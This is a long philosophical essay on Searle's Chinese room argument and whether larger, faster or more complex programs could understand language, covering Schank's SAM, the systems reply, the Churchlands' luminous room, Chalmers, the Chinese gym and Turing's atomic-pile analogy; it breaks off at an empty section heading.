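# Could a Large or Fast Enough Computer Program Understand When Simple Programs Do Not?

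## Searle's argument, and the reply that the programs are too simple

The American philosopher John Searle set out the Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are good enough to pass for a native speaker's, but the person has no idea what the questions mean. Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program, since a computer following the rules has nothing the person lacks.

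Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Some critics of Searle's argument reply that his example, a person shuffling slips of paper, is too small, slow or crude a system to show what a much larger or faster program would do.

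The dispute uses two terms from linguistics. Syntax is the form and arrangement of symbols, which is all that a program's rules refer to. Semantics is what symbols, or states of mind, mean or are about. Understanding a sentence requires at least grasping what it means. Whether it also requires consciousness is a separate dispute. Searle later linked understanding to consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that his 1980 argument does not directly support that link, and that someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating any experience. The 1980 argument relies only on understanding in the sense of grasping meaning.

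### Schank's story programs

Searle took his example from the work of computer scientist Roger Schank's group at Yale University, which wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. A script, in Schank's sense, is a stock sequence of events for a familiar occasion, with slots for the people and things involved. The restaurant script, as described in Bower (1979), has props (tables, a menu, a bill, a tip), roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner) and starting conditions, such as the customer being hungry and having money. When a story matched the script, SAM filled the slots with details from the story and used the script to supply whatever the story had left out.

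Lehnert gives an example of SAM answering questions about a story in *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975). John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and hands him a menu. He orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention eating or paying. SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate, and "John" when asked who paid the bill. When asked whether the waiter had given John a menu, it replied that the hostess had. It printed "Probably" when asked whether John enjoyed the lobster.

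SAM used a simple method to answer many questions beginning with "why". It found the act in a small fixed table of goals and gave the next goal as the answer. Eating was at the top of the table. Below it, in order, were going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and below those were minor acts such as getting a menu. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM answered "So he could order", because getting a menu leads to ordering. When asked why he paid, it answered "So he could leave", because leaving comes after paying. The script also included stock mishaps that could serve as reasons. If John left after being told he would have to wait an hour for a table, SAM could give the wait as his reason. SAM could not answer questions that needed knowledge from outside the script. Lehnert lists "Why did John order a hamburger?" as one of these, and says that little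 could be done about them yet. She also could not say how a program would tell that smoke from a wall is alarming while smoke from a steakhouse barbecue is not.

In 1975 SAM had three full scripts, for riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script was the largest, at about 64,000 characters, roughly the length of ten thousand English words. The longest story anyone had tried on SAM had nine sentences and took about eight minutes to process. In it, John has his pocket picked on the subway, cannot pay for his lasagna and ends up washing dishes. SAM could also print a paraphrase of a restaurant story in Chinese.

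In *Plans*, a 1977 chapter, Schank and Abelson wrote that SAM could understand any story for which it had the knowledge, if only all stories were made of scripts, but that nobody could put in every script. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, described scripts as "prepackaged sequences of causal chains" and admitted that his group's programs had hardly remembered anything. When he said that SAM understood a story, he meant that it could build a linked chain of causes representing what had happened. That is a much more modest claim than the one Searle set out to refute. Searle chose the stronger claim because the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do, and he said he liked how straightforward that was.

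### The room

Searle designed the room to match this machinery part by part. He imagines himself locked in with three batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another by shape alone. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English instructions the program. He doesn't know that they use these names. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To someone reading his answers, the Chinese and English ones are equally good. But while he knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, all he knows about the Chinese symbols is that one follows another.

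Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and that it would also apply to any simulation of human thought on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Every argument about scale bears on that step, because the program in the room is already far more capable than SAM. SAM answered a few questions about restaurants, all in the third person, while the room passes for a native speaker. The philosopher David Cole, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, noticed that Searle says little about the conversation. A real one would include questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not be Searle's own. Without these details, the reader pictures a rule book of about SAM's size and credits it with the work of a whole person. A critic therefore has to argue that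 a man with baskets of symbols is a misleading picture of any program able to do what the room does. Objecting that SAM was too simple to understand would not answer Searle, because he never relied on SAM's weakness.

### The axioms, and what they leave open

Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), restated the argument as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal. Their rules operate on symbols without reference to any meaning.
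2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics, and is not sufficient to produce it.

Conclusion: programs do not amount to minds, and are not sufficient to produce them.

Few people dispute the second axiom, and the argument depends mostly on the third. Searle supports the third axiom in two ways. He says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, and also that it is, at one level, true by definition and a logical truth. A logical truth would hold for programs of every size, so enlarging the program could not help. But if the axiom rests on the Chinese room, it is a generalisation from a single imagined case, and a critic may fairly ask whether cases of another size would come out the same way. Those who appeal to scale are in effect treating the axiom as a generalisation. When pressed, Searle defends it as a logical truth,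 on the ground that people can give a program's symbols any interpretation they like.

Searle argued that nothing thinks solely because it runs a certain program. He did not argue, as people often suppose, that machines cannot think. Brains are machines, he said, and they think. He allowed that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might think too, and called the matter "up for grabs". He even accepted that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a brain can be described as running some program. In his view, brains produce minds through specific biological causes, and an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

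Searle argues that a programmed computer understands nothing. He grants that understanding comes in degrees: he follows stories well in English, less well in French, still less in German and not at all in Chinese. But he puts the computer at the bottom of that list, with his car and his adding machine, and writes that its understanding is not partial or incomplete; "it is zero". In 1990 he compared this to American football, saying that the computer is not even playing, let alone part of the way to the goal line.

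If SAM had understood a little, the natural response would be to build a larger program of the same kind. Searle's verdict that SAM understood nothing rules out the simple picture in which every addition to a program adds some understanding, but it leaves open a threshold effect, where understanding is absent below some scale and present above it. A bridge, for example, carries no one across until it reaches the far bank. Someone can therefore agree with Searle about SAM and still expect a bigger program to understand. To exclude that possibility, Searle needs his third axiom to hold at every scale, and the case of SAM cannot establish that it does.

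### The systems reply

Searle first heard the most common objection at Berkeley, where he taught. According to this objection, the man in the room understands no Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system does understand it.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the working in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so neither would the system. Searle added that the reply would also imply that a stomach understands, which nobody believes. A stomach has inputs and outputs too, and somebody could describe what goes on in between as information processing.

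The computer scientist John McCarthy had answered this by April 1980, some months before Searle's article appeared in print. His *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) calls the man Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, provided it meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher Jack Copeland made the related point that parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though the person usually cannot solve them.

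This reply seems to deserve more consideration than Searle gave it. He infers that because the man does not understand, nothing inside him does, and Copeland's example shows that this kind of inference can fail. But Searle also asks what reason there is, apart from the good answers, to believe that the memorised process understands anything, and this objection survives because the dispute is about whether good answers are evidence of understanding. McCarthy and Copeland show that the room does not rule out understanding, but not that any is present.

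The memorising story also relies on our imagining a program of manageable size. An actor could learn a restaurant script of ten thousand words, but nobody could learn a program that converses on any subject. Searle needs only that memorising it be possible in principle, which is fair, but then nobody has any experience to support their confidence about what would go on in the head of someone who had done it.

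### What "more scale" could mean

The reply from scale builds on the systems reply. If the whole system is what might understand, then it matters what kind of system it is. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's argument to that of a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed enlarging the room until it held a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, and said that such a system would certainly know Chinese. The Churchlands and Kurzweil both object that Searle chose an example in which nobody could expect to notice understanding.

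"Scale" can mean size, speed or complexity, and SAM illustrates the difference. A modern computer would be faster, cutting SAM's eight minutes to almost nothing, but the program and its answers would stay the same. Adding scripts for the dentist and the football game would make the program larger, since it would have more rules and stored facts, but each script could remain largely separate from the others. If every script changed what the program expects in every other, the program would also become more complex, meaning that its parts would depend on one another in more intricate ways. Many writers expect understanding to come by emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack. Emergence could in principle depend on size, speed or complexity, and it could be gradual or sudden.

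Language models have made this debate less hypothetical. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, that learns to predict text. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters, replace the hand-written scripts used in SAM. Schank's team could rarely be surprised by the sentence or two their program printed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, whereas a language model writes many paragraphs that surprise its makers. As late as 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was so close to science fiction. Language models now write essays and software, pass professional exams and converse in fluent Chinese. They are still programs in Searle's sense. A person with the list of parameters, enough paper and a very long time could work out each reply by hand without knowing what it was about. But programs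 have grown from three scripts to billions of parameters or more, and researchers can vary their size on purpose.

People who say that Searle's programs were too simple may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence. The most cautious is that small or slow systems mislead our intuitions, so the Chinese room doesn't show whether a computer could understand. Someone could accept this intuition claim and still believe that no program will ever understand. Its defenders have to show that judgements about such cases are unreliable and that Searle's argument depends on such a judgement.

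A stronger claim is that a certain size, speed or complexity is necessary for understanding. This would explain why SAM failed to understand, but it gives no reason to think that anything else does. Searle could accept it without giving up any part of his argument, since brains are large and complex too.

Only the sufficiency claim contradicts Searle. It holds that a large enough system, suitably organised, will understand. A hurricane is enormous and has many interacting parts but understands nothing, so a defender has to say which organisation counts and why. The organisation may turn out to produce the understanding, with scale only making that organisation possible. Fluent conversation will not settle the matter, because Searle assumed from the start that the room was perfectly fluent. A defender needs evidence that large systems have something, besides good answers, that the man with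 the rule book lacks.

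## The comparison with light, and Searle's answer

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed Searle's three axioms together with a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, *Could a Machine Think?* The Churchlands aim most of their criticism at his third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. "Perhaps this axiom is true," they write, but they deny that Searle knows it.

They complain that the axiom begs the question, meaning that it assumes what Searle set out to prove. They estimate that the third axiom already contains 90 percent of his conclusion that programs are not sufficient for minds. Classical AI, the tradition of writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols, was based on the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbol processing, with the right inputs and outputs, would produce the mental states people have, and anyone who starts from the third axiom has already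 assumed that this hypothesis is false.

Searle's independent support for the axiom is the Chinese room, so the Churchlands have to show that the room doesn't support it. They do this with a parallel argument whose conclusion we now know is false.

### The luminous room

The parallel argument belongs to the years just after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves but few people yet appreciated how closely the two behave alike. It runs:

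1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces do not amount to luminance, and are not sufficient to produce it.

Conclusion: electricity and magnetism do not amount to light, and are not sufficient to produce it.

A critic of Maxwell could have supported the third axiom with a demonstration in which a man in a dark room pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it stays dark. The critic would find it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

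Maxwell might reply that the magnet moves far too slowly, by a factor of 10¹⁵. The critic would answer that frequency has nothing to do with it, because on Maxwell's own theory the room already contains everything essential to light. (Searle says the same about speed: a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.) Or Maxwell might insist that the room really does contain light, only too feeble to see. He would be right, and in the 1860s people would have laughed at him. The Churchlands leave him three things to say:

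- The third axiom is false, and it begs the question however plausible it sounds.
- The dark room reveals nothing either way about the nature of light.
- Only continued research can settle the matter, by finding out whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does under the right conditions.

They recommend the same response to classical AI. They also point out that intelligent people have often assumed that what they could not imagine was impossible. The philosopher George Berkeley could not see how compression waves in air could be sound, and the poets Blake and Goethe could not believe that light could be made of small particles.

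The recommendation fits Maxwell better than it fits AI. The axiom about forces can be called false because Maxwell turned out to be right, but a defender of AI can only call Searle's axiom unproven. By 1864 Maxwell had also calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel and found a figure close to the measured speed of light. Classical AI had no comparable evidence connecting symbol processing with meaning. The luminous room therefore shows that an argument of Searle's form can fail, but leaves open whether Searle's own argument does.

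### How dark the room is

The physics determines what kind of scale effect the comparison supports. A moving magnet changes the magnetic field around it. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, and the disturbance travels outward at the speed of light, about 3×10⁸ metres a second. Its wavelength is that speed divided by the number of oscillations a second.

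If the man completes one oscillation a second, the wavelength is about 3×10⁸ metres, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Orange light has a wavelength of about 6×10⁻⁷ metres and oscillates about 5×10¹⁴ times a second, so the man is too slow by a factor of 5×10¹⁴. The Churchlands' figure of 10¹⁵ is twice that, and would be exact if each oscillation took two seconds.

Frequency also governs how much energy the man sends out. A magnet is a dipole, a pair of opposite poles, and a dipole of fixed strength radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency. For a magnet turning end over end, the power is

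P = μ₀m²(2πf)⁴ / 6πc³

where m is the strength of the magnet, f the number of turns a second, c the speed of light and μ₀ a constant of nature, about 1.26×10⁻⁶ in standard units. Doubling the frequency multiplies the power by sixteen. A magnet with a strength of one ampere-square-metre, turning once a second, radiates about 4×10⁻³⁰ watts. It would need some 2,700 years to give off as much energy as one photon of orange light carries. (Pumping the magnet up and down without turning it radiates even less.) Raising the frequency to that of orange light would multiply the power by about 6×10⁵⁸, though no real magnet could turn so fast, since its ends would have to outrun light.

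Even "feeble light" overstates what fills the room. The man is surrounded by a slowly changing magnetic field, and only a minute part of it escapes as a wave. Close to a slow source, most of the changing field stays tied to the source, and at one oscillation a second, "close" means within about 50,000 kilometres.

But that part is not zero, and the formula has no minimum frequency for radiation. The man's waves and orange light differ only in amount and wavelength. The sharp boundary between dark and bright comes from the human retina, which responds to wavelengths between roughly 4×10⁻⁷ and 7×10⁻⁷ metres.

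### Faint understanding, or none

If the comparison holds point by point, the Chinese room contains a little real understanding, and a faster or larger version would contain more. This contradicts Searle's claim that the room contains none. The comparison also does not support the view that understanding appears only above some threshold of speed or size. That view needs a different physical comparison, such as the critical mass of uranium.

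A defender of thresholds might object that a dark room contains no light in the ordinary sense of the word. *Scientifically Induced Conceptual Change?*, a discussion of Churchland's views on light, considers the argument that electromagnetic theory changed the concept of light, because phrases such as "invisible light" make sense only given that theory. Someone who keeps the older concept can say that light starts where human vision starts. Similarly, they could reserve the word "understanding" for amounts that people can notice. This would give a threshold, but it would depend on the observers and would not show when a program begins to grasp meanings.

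The comparison has another weakness, which its defenders seldom mention. The man with the magnet produces no visible light, but the man with the rule book produces perfect Chinese, as one would expect from a great deal of understanding. An observer outside the room would therefore see no sign that understanding was faint or missing. It seems missing only when the man asks himself whether he understands, and, as McCarthy and Copeland argued in defence of the systems reply, he may be unable to detect understanding that belongs to the process he carries out. If the room contains any understanding, he misses it for some reason other than its faintness.

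The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, so they aren't claiming that it understands faintly. They praise the critics who "bite the bullet" and say that the whole room does understand, but only for refusing to accept the third axiom. The Churchlands think the room doesn't understand because its architecture, meaning its overall plan of processing, is wrong.

The Churchlands draw this conclusion from the record of classical AI, where the gains from greater speed and memory began to shrink in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Simulations of how the visual system recognises objects took far longer than real vision, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programs also needed enormous stores of background knowledge, and as a store grew, it became harder to find the relevant part in time. Adding scripts to SAM would have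 led to the same problem. The Churchlands think a brain avoids much of this problem by processing millions of signals at once.

So in the Churchlands' view, speeding up the magnet would eventually produce visible light, but speeding up the rule book would not produce understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker reads the comparison as a point about speed, but the Churchlands' own diagnosis is different. Their position is consistent because they use the luminous room only to discredit an inference. It supports the intuition claim, that small or slow systems are a poor guide to what other systems can do. Anyone who uses it to argue that a large enough program will understand goes further than the Churchlands did.

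Maxwell's theory gives a formula for how much a waved magnet radiates, but nobody has a formula for how much a rule book understands. The computer scientist Robert Damper draws a related contrast in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*. A defender of Searle had compared the Chinese room to Einstein's imagining what he would see if he rode on a beam of light. Damper doubts the comparison because physics has sound theory to guide such imagining and the philosophy of mind has none. He adds that even in physics, Einstein's intuitions were sometimes famously wrong.

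Damper accuses Searle of undersupposing, the philosopher Roy Sorensen's term for describing an imaginary case in too little detail. Readers then fill in different details and end up arguing about different cases. Searle doesn't say how the program works, how it handles knowledge of the world, or how it would answer a question about what the speaker had asked two questions earlier. Damper thinks this explains why more than twenty-one years of argument had settled nothing. He writes that Searle could not fill in the details because nobody knew how to build such a program.

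A language model could now supply the missing rule book, which answers part of Damper's complaint. His contrast with physics still holds, and it is an equally good reason to doubt Searle's confidence that the room understands nothing and anyone else's confidence that it understands a little.

### Searle's dilemma

Searle replied in the same issue that the two cases are not alike. The explanation of light by electromagnetic radiation is "a causal story right down to the ground", because physicists can describe how the radiation is produced, how it travels and what it does to whatever it strikes. Formal symbols, he argued, have no physical powers, and as symbols they can only bring about the next step when the program runs. It made sense to wait for further research into electromagnetism, but physicists will not discover hidden properties of 0s and 1s, whose only relevant properties are abstract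 ones that mathematicians already know.

Searle answers the Churchlands with a dilemma about what they mean by "syntax". If they mean the abstract program, the comparison with light fails because an abstract program has no causal powers. If they mean the physical machine that runs the program, the comparison works, since machines do give off things, as Searle's own computers gave off heat and a hum. He thinks it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness too, but scientifically out of the question. Even if one did, the hardware would be producing the consciousness, which conflicts with the strong AI view that the hardware doesn't matter.

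Searle also accuses the Churchlands of misdescribing strong AI. They treat it as the view that computers might turn out to think, which research could discover. He understands it as the view that a computer with the right program must be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running that program. This objection seems weaker than the dilemma. In 1864 it was an open question whether light was electromagnetic radiation, but given that it is, anything that emits such radiation at the right wavelength must be emitting light. Research can investigate whether a necessary connection of this kind holds.

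To show that his axiom is a logical truth, Searle asks what could make the shuffling of symbols in the room into specifically Chinese thoughts, when the man could just as well read the symbols as chess moves. That argument is about what fixes the meaning of symbols, and it needs separate treatment. The dilemma depends instead on "syntax" having only two possible meanings, an abstract program or a particular kind of hardware.

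### Running programs, and recipes for cakes

Searle's critics answer that a running program is a third thing. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) starts with a program lying on a shelf, which can't cause anything or even add 2 and 2. He suspects that some of Searle's supporters confuse this obvious truth with the claim that a running program could not produce understanding. He grants that Searle himself avoids this confusion. Searle's claim, as Dennett restates it, is that you can't give a mind to an object that lacks one by reorganising which of its states lead to which others. Dennett holds that such reorganising "is precisely what could give something a mind".

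Dennett says that running syntax on a fast enough machine is sufficient only for derived meaning, the kind that a written sentence has because of how people use it. He adds that there is no other kind, even in human heads. Someone who believes that human thoughts have meaning in their own right will therefore not accept his rejection of the third axiom.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), makes the point about running programs without that commitment, using a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because a recipe is text and has no crumbs, but the cake made by following it does. In the same way, Chalmers says, a program is purely syntactic and nobody should expect it to have a mind, but the machine running it is a physical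 object with causes and effects inside it.

Chalmers also says that a physical system runs a program if its parts have states that correspond to the program's states, and if those physical states reliably cause one another in the pattern the program specifies. If an ordinary computer simulates someone's brain neuron by neuron, each neuron has a corresponding voltage at its own location in the computer's memory, and these voltages affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. The computer and the brain therefore have the same causal organisation, even though they are made of different materials.

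Causal organisation gives a way out of Searle's dilemma. It is physical, so it can have effects. Many different materials can have the same organisation, so a supporter of strong AI can still say that the material is irrelevant. The Churchlands could then compare electromagnetic waves with organised causal processes instead of with abstract symbols.

But the cake parody only partly answers Searle because a recipe, unlike a program, specifies its ingredients. A cake gets its crumbliness from flour and eggs, and following the same steps with sand would not produce a cake. Searle could accept everything Chalmers says about recipes and reply that understanding, like crumbliness, depends on the ingredients, which in his view are specific biological processes of the brain.

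Chalmers sees that he needs a further argument, so he divides properties into two kinds. Some depend on what a system is made of or how fast it moves. A huge set of billiard balls that slowly went through the same interactions as a hurricane would not be a hurricane. Other properties depend only on causal organisation, so anything that copies the organisation has them too. A simulation of a system with a causal loop, for example, also has a causal loop. Damper gives a more practical example, a computer that replaces a car engine's old mechanical controller by simulating it. With sensors and controls attached, the simulation does control the engine. We therefore can't use Searle's simulated rainstorm to settle whether a program could understand until someone has shown which kind of property understanding is.

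Chalmers's argument that the mind belongs to the second kind is about consciousness, including the conscious experience of understanding Chinese. He imagines a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. Tiny demons replace the neurons in her head one by one, each doing its neuron's job exactly. Neighbouring demons then merge, keeping their records on slips of paper, until a single demon is updating billions of slips. This final system is a Chinese room, and it has the same pattern of cause and effect as the speaker's brain. If her experience disappeared along the way, it either faded gradually or vanished at some point, while she behaved exactly as before. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the final system has the same experiences as the original speaker.

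If he is right, the room is as fully conscious as the Chinese speaker, and only the slow pace and the distracting worker make this hard to believe. So people who distrust Searle's intuition still disagree about the room. Chalmers finds a whole mind in this version, the physics of the luminous room suggests a trace of one, and the Churchlands say that a rule-following room has none. Chalmers's result applies to programs that copy a brain's causal organisation in fine detail. He leaves open which other programs would suffice, so he gives no reason to think that a program understands merely because it is large.

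### The Chinese gym

The Churchlands favour neural networks. In their simplest example, a layer of input units sends signals along connections of different strengths to a hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds up what it receives and sends a signal to an output layer. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs. Such a network spreads its information over all its connections, keeps working if some of them are lost, and does not work by applying rules to symbols. The Churchlands conclude that Searle's argument, even if sound, would not apply to it.

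Searle disagreed, and moved the thought experiment to a gym full of men who speak only English. The men carry out the operations of the units and connections in a network, and together they correctly answer questions in Chinese. Searle sees no way for the group as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means. He adds that parallel processing changes nothing in principle, because one machine working step by step can compute anything that many machines can working in parallel.

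Other writers had already imagined crowds of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, and the hero concludes that no thinking took place. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in the pattern of neurons firing in a brain.

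The Churchlands reply that it doesn't matter that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in a brain understands English either. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with an average of more than 10³ connections each. They calculate that a simulation with one person for each neuron and one fast-running child for each connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths (nearly 19,000 at the 1990 population of about 5.3 billion). They think that if someone did build this system, with every pathway copied faithfully from a human brain, it would be natural to assume that it could think. They don't consider this guaranteed, because their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

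This reply depends mainly on the faithful copying of a brain's organisation. A group of 10^14 people passing messages at random would be just as large, but it would give the Churchlands no reason to expect thought. Size matters because nobody could reproduce that organisation with fewer parts. The reply therefore fits the claim that scale is necessary for understanding, but it relies on organisation for sufficiency.

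Enlarging the crowd doesn't change everyone's intuition in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the physicist Roger Penrose imagined a gym the size of India and still found it very implausible that any disembodied understanding accompanied the calculations. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. They too would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. Cole's example gives us good reason to distrust the judgment of anyone who imagines being part of the system, whatever its size.

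In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), Copeland pictures the players handing one another green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red ones for signals that inhibit it, while a trainer shouts out changes to their lists. He finds two faulty steps in Searle's argument. Searle first infers that the whole gym can't understand Chinese because none of the players can, but a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. Searle then infers that a real neural network can't understand Chinese because the gym, which simulates one, can't. Copeland points out that Searle rejects this kind of inference everywhere else, and that his rainstorm example is meant to show that a simulation can lack what the real thing has. By the same reasoning, a gym that understands nothing could be simulating a network that understands a great deal.

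Copeland's second objection, about simulation, works only if the network is something other than a program. The Churchlands had in mind networks that could exist as physical devices, and they describe chips that the engineer Carver Mead modeled on a cat's retina and an owl's inner ear. But most people in 1990 ran their networks as programs on ordinary computers, as Searle noted, and language models today run as programs on digital chips. Someone working through a language model's arithmetic by hand would be running the same program as the chips, so this objection would no longer apply, though Copeland's objection about parts and wholes still would.

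*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) treats the existence and properties of neural networks as empirical evidence that Searle's argument is invalid, but acknowledges that he meant the argument to apply regardless of the technology. That undermines the evidence, because Searle never ruled out a network that performs well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write, with sceptics holding that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning at any size.

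As Searle understands the Churchlands, they suggest that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, just as whole brains have features that single neurons lack. "That is, of course, a possibility," he writes, "but it has nothing to do with computation." He therefore accepts that a very large system might understand, but denies that it would understand because of the program it was running.

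Suppose a gym of 10¹⁴ people did understand Chinese, and we replaced the people with silicon chips while keeping the causal organisation exactly the same. If the system still understood Chinese, the understanding came from the organisation, and Chalmers would be right to credit the running program. If it no longer did, the understanding came from something about the people or the gym's size, and Searle would be right that the program was not responsible. Searle's concession is compatible with either outcome, and he describes no observation that would distinguish them.

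## Critical mass, phase transitions and other thresholds in physics

Unlike the luminous room, some comparisons with physics involve a threshold. The mathematician Alan Turing made one in the last section of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), forty years before the Churchlands wrote. He compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called.

### Turing's atomic pile

Turing was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. The objection was that a machine can only do what people tell it to. A person might put an idea into a machine and get some response, but the machine would then fall quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it.

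In a small atomic pile, a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", giving back less than one idea on average for each idea they receive, and that a few are supercritical and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

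The arithmetic depends on one number, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A single neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total, counting the first neutron, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.9, one neutron leads to a total of 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the hundredth generation alone has about 13,800 neutrons. But the total also rises steeply as k approaches the threshold of 1 from below. It is 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999.

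Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. Doubling the width of a lump of uranium multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rises. Although k rises smoothly and the individual atoms don't change, adding more uranium can produce a different kind of behavior, because a chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1.

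Adding more material doesn't always produce a chain reaction. Pure uranium-238, the most common form of the metal, will not sustain one at any size, because even if no neutrons escape, each is replaced by fewer than one on average. Shape matters too, since uranium that would be critical as a ball may lose too many neutrons as a thin sheet. Searle could accept all this physics and say that programs are like uranium-238, in that no increase in size would make them understand.

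Turing's threshold also concerns how many new ideas a mind produces, not whether it understands. By his account, most people fall below the critical level, yet they still understand what others tell them. A supercritical machine would answer Lovelace's objection about originality, but Searle could still ask whether it knew what its ideas meant.

Turing called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not a proof. He guessed that a machine with a billion binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, could play his imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He expected programming to be a bigger obstacle than size, and proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

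### Would a supercritical machine still be a machine?

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas replied to Turing as part of a wider argument that minds are not machines. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. His example was a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in this system". Lucas argued that every machine, however complicated, embodies such a system, so there is always a formula that the machine can't produce as true but that a person can see is true.

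Turing's analogy with an atomic pile challenged that last step. Lucas agreed that complexity often brings differences in kind, and that a complicated enough machine might become unpredictable even in principle and start to have a mind of its own. But he said it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". By a machine, Lucas meant something whose operation we can understand from the operation of its parts, where each part either does what its construction and starting state determine or chooses at random among a definite number of options. He thought that anything that no longer fit this description would be a mind, and that people would have created it by building it from valves and relays instead of by having children.

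A supercritical atomic pile behaves very differently from a small one, yet physicists explain both by what individual neutrons do. A machine might likewise change in kind and still be a machine in Lucas's sense, a possibility this reply leaves out.

Unpredictability is not a good sign of such a change either. Turing wrote a program using only 1,000 units of storage that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier ones. So even a tiny program can be unpredictable in practice, and enlarging a program never makes it unpredictable in principle. A language model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word on a fixed list, and then usually picks one by a weighted random draw. This fits Lucas's definition of a machine exactly. It would still fit if the model had a thousand times as many parameters, so if a language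 model ever understands anything, it will do so as a machine in his sense.

That leaves Lucas with the argument from Gödel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that philosophers have raised numerous objections to it. Lucas himself discusses one of the most serious, which is that a person can see that the formula is true only if the machine is consistent, and there is no absolute proof of that. He answers that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, but his argument needs more than an assumption. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that no machine can do everything a mind can do, so a program unable to prove its Gödel formula could still understand an order for lobster.

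Lucas's reply resembles Searle's concession about the Chinese gym. Both allow that a huge assembly of parts might have a mind, but deny that this would help their opponents. Lucas's argument is mostly about what to call such a system, while Searle's is about what would cause it to understand, a question that renaming the system doesn't answer.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines

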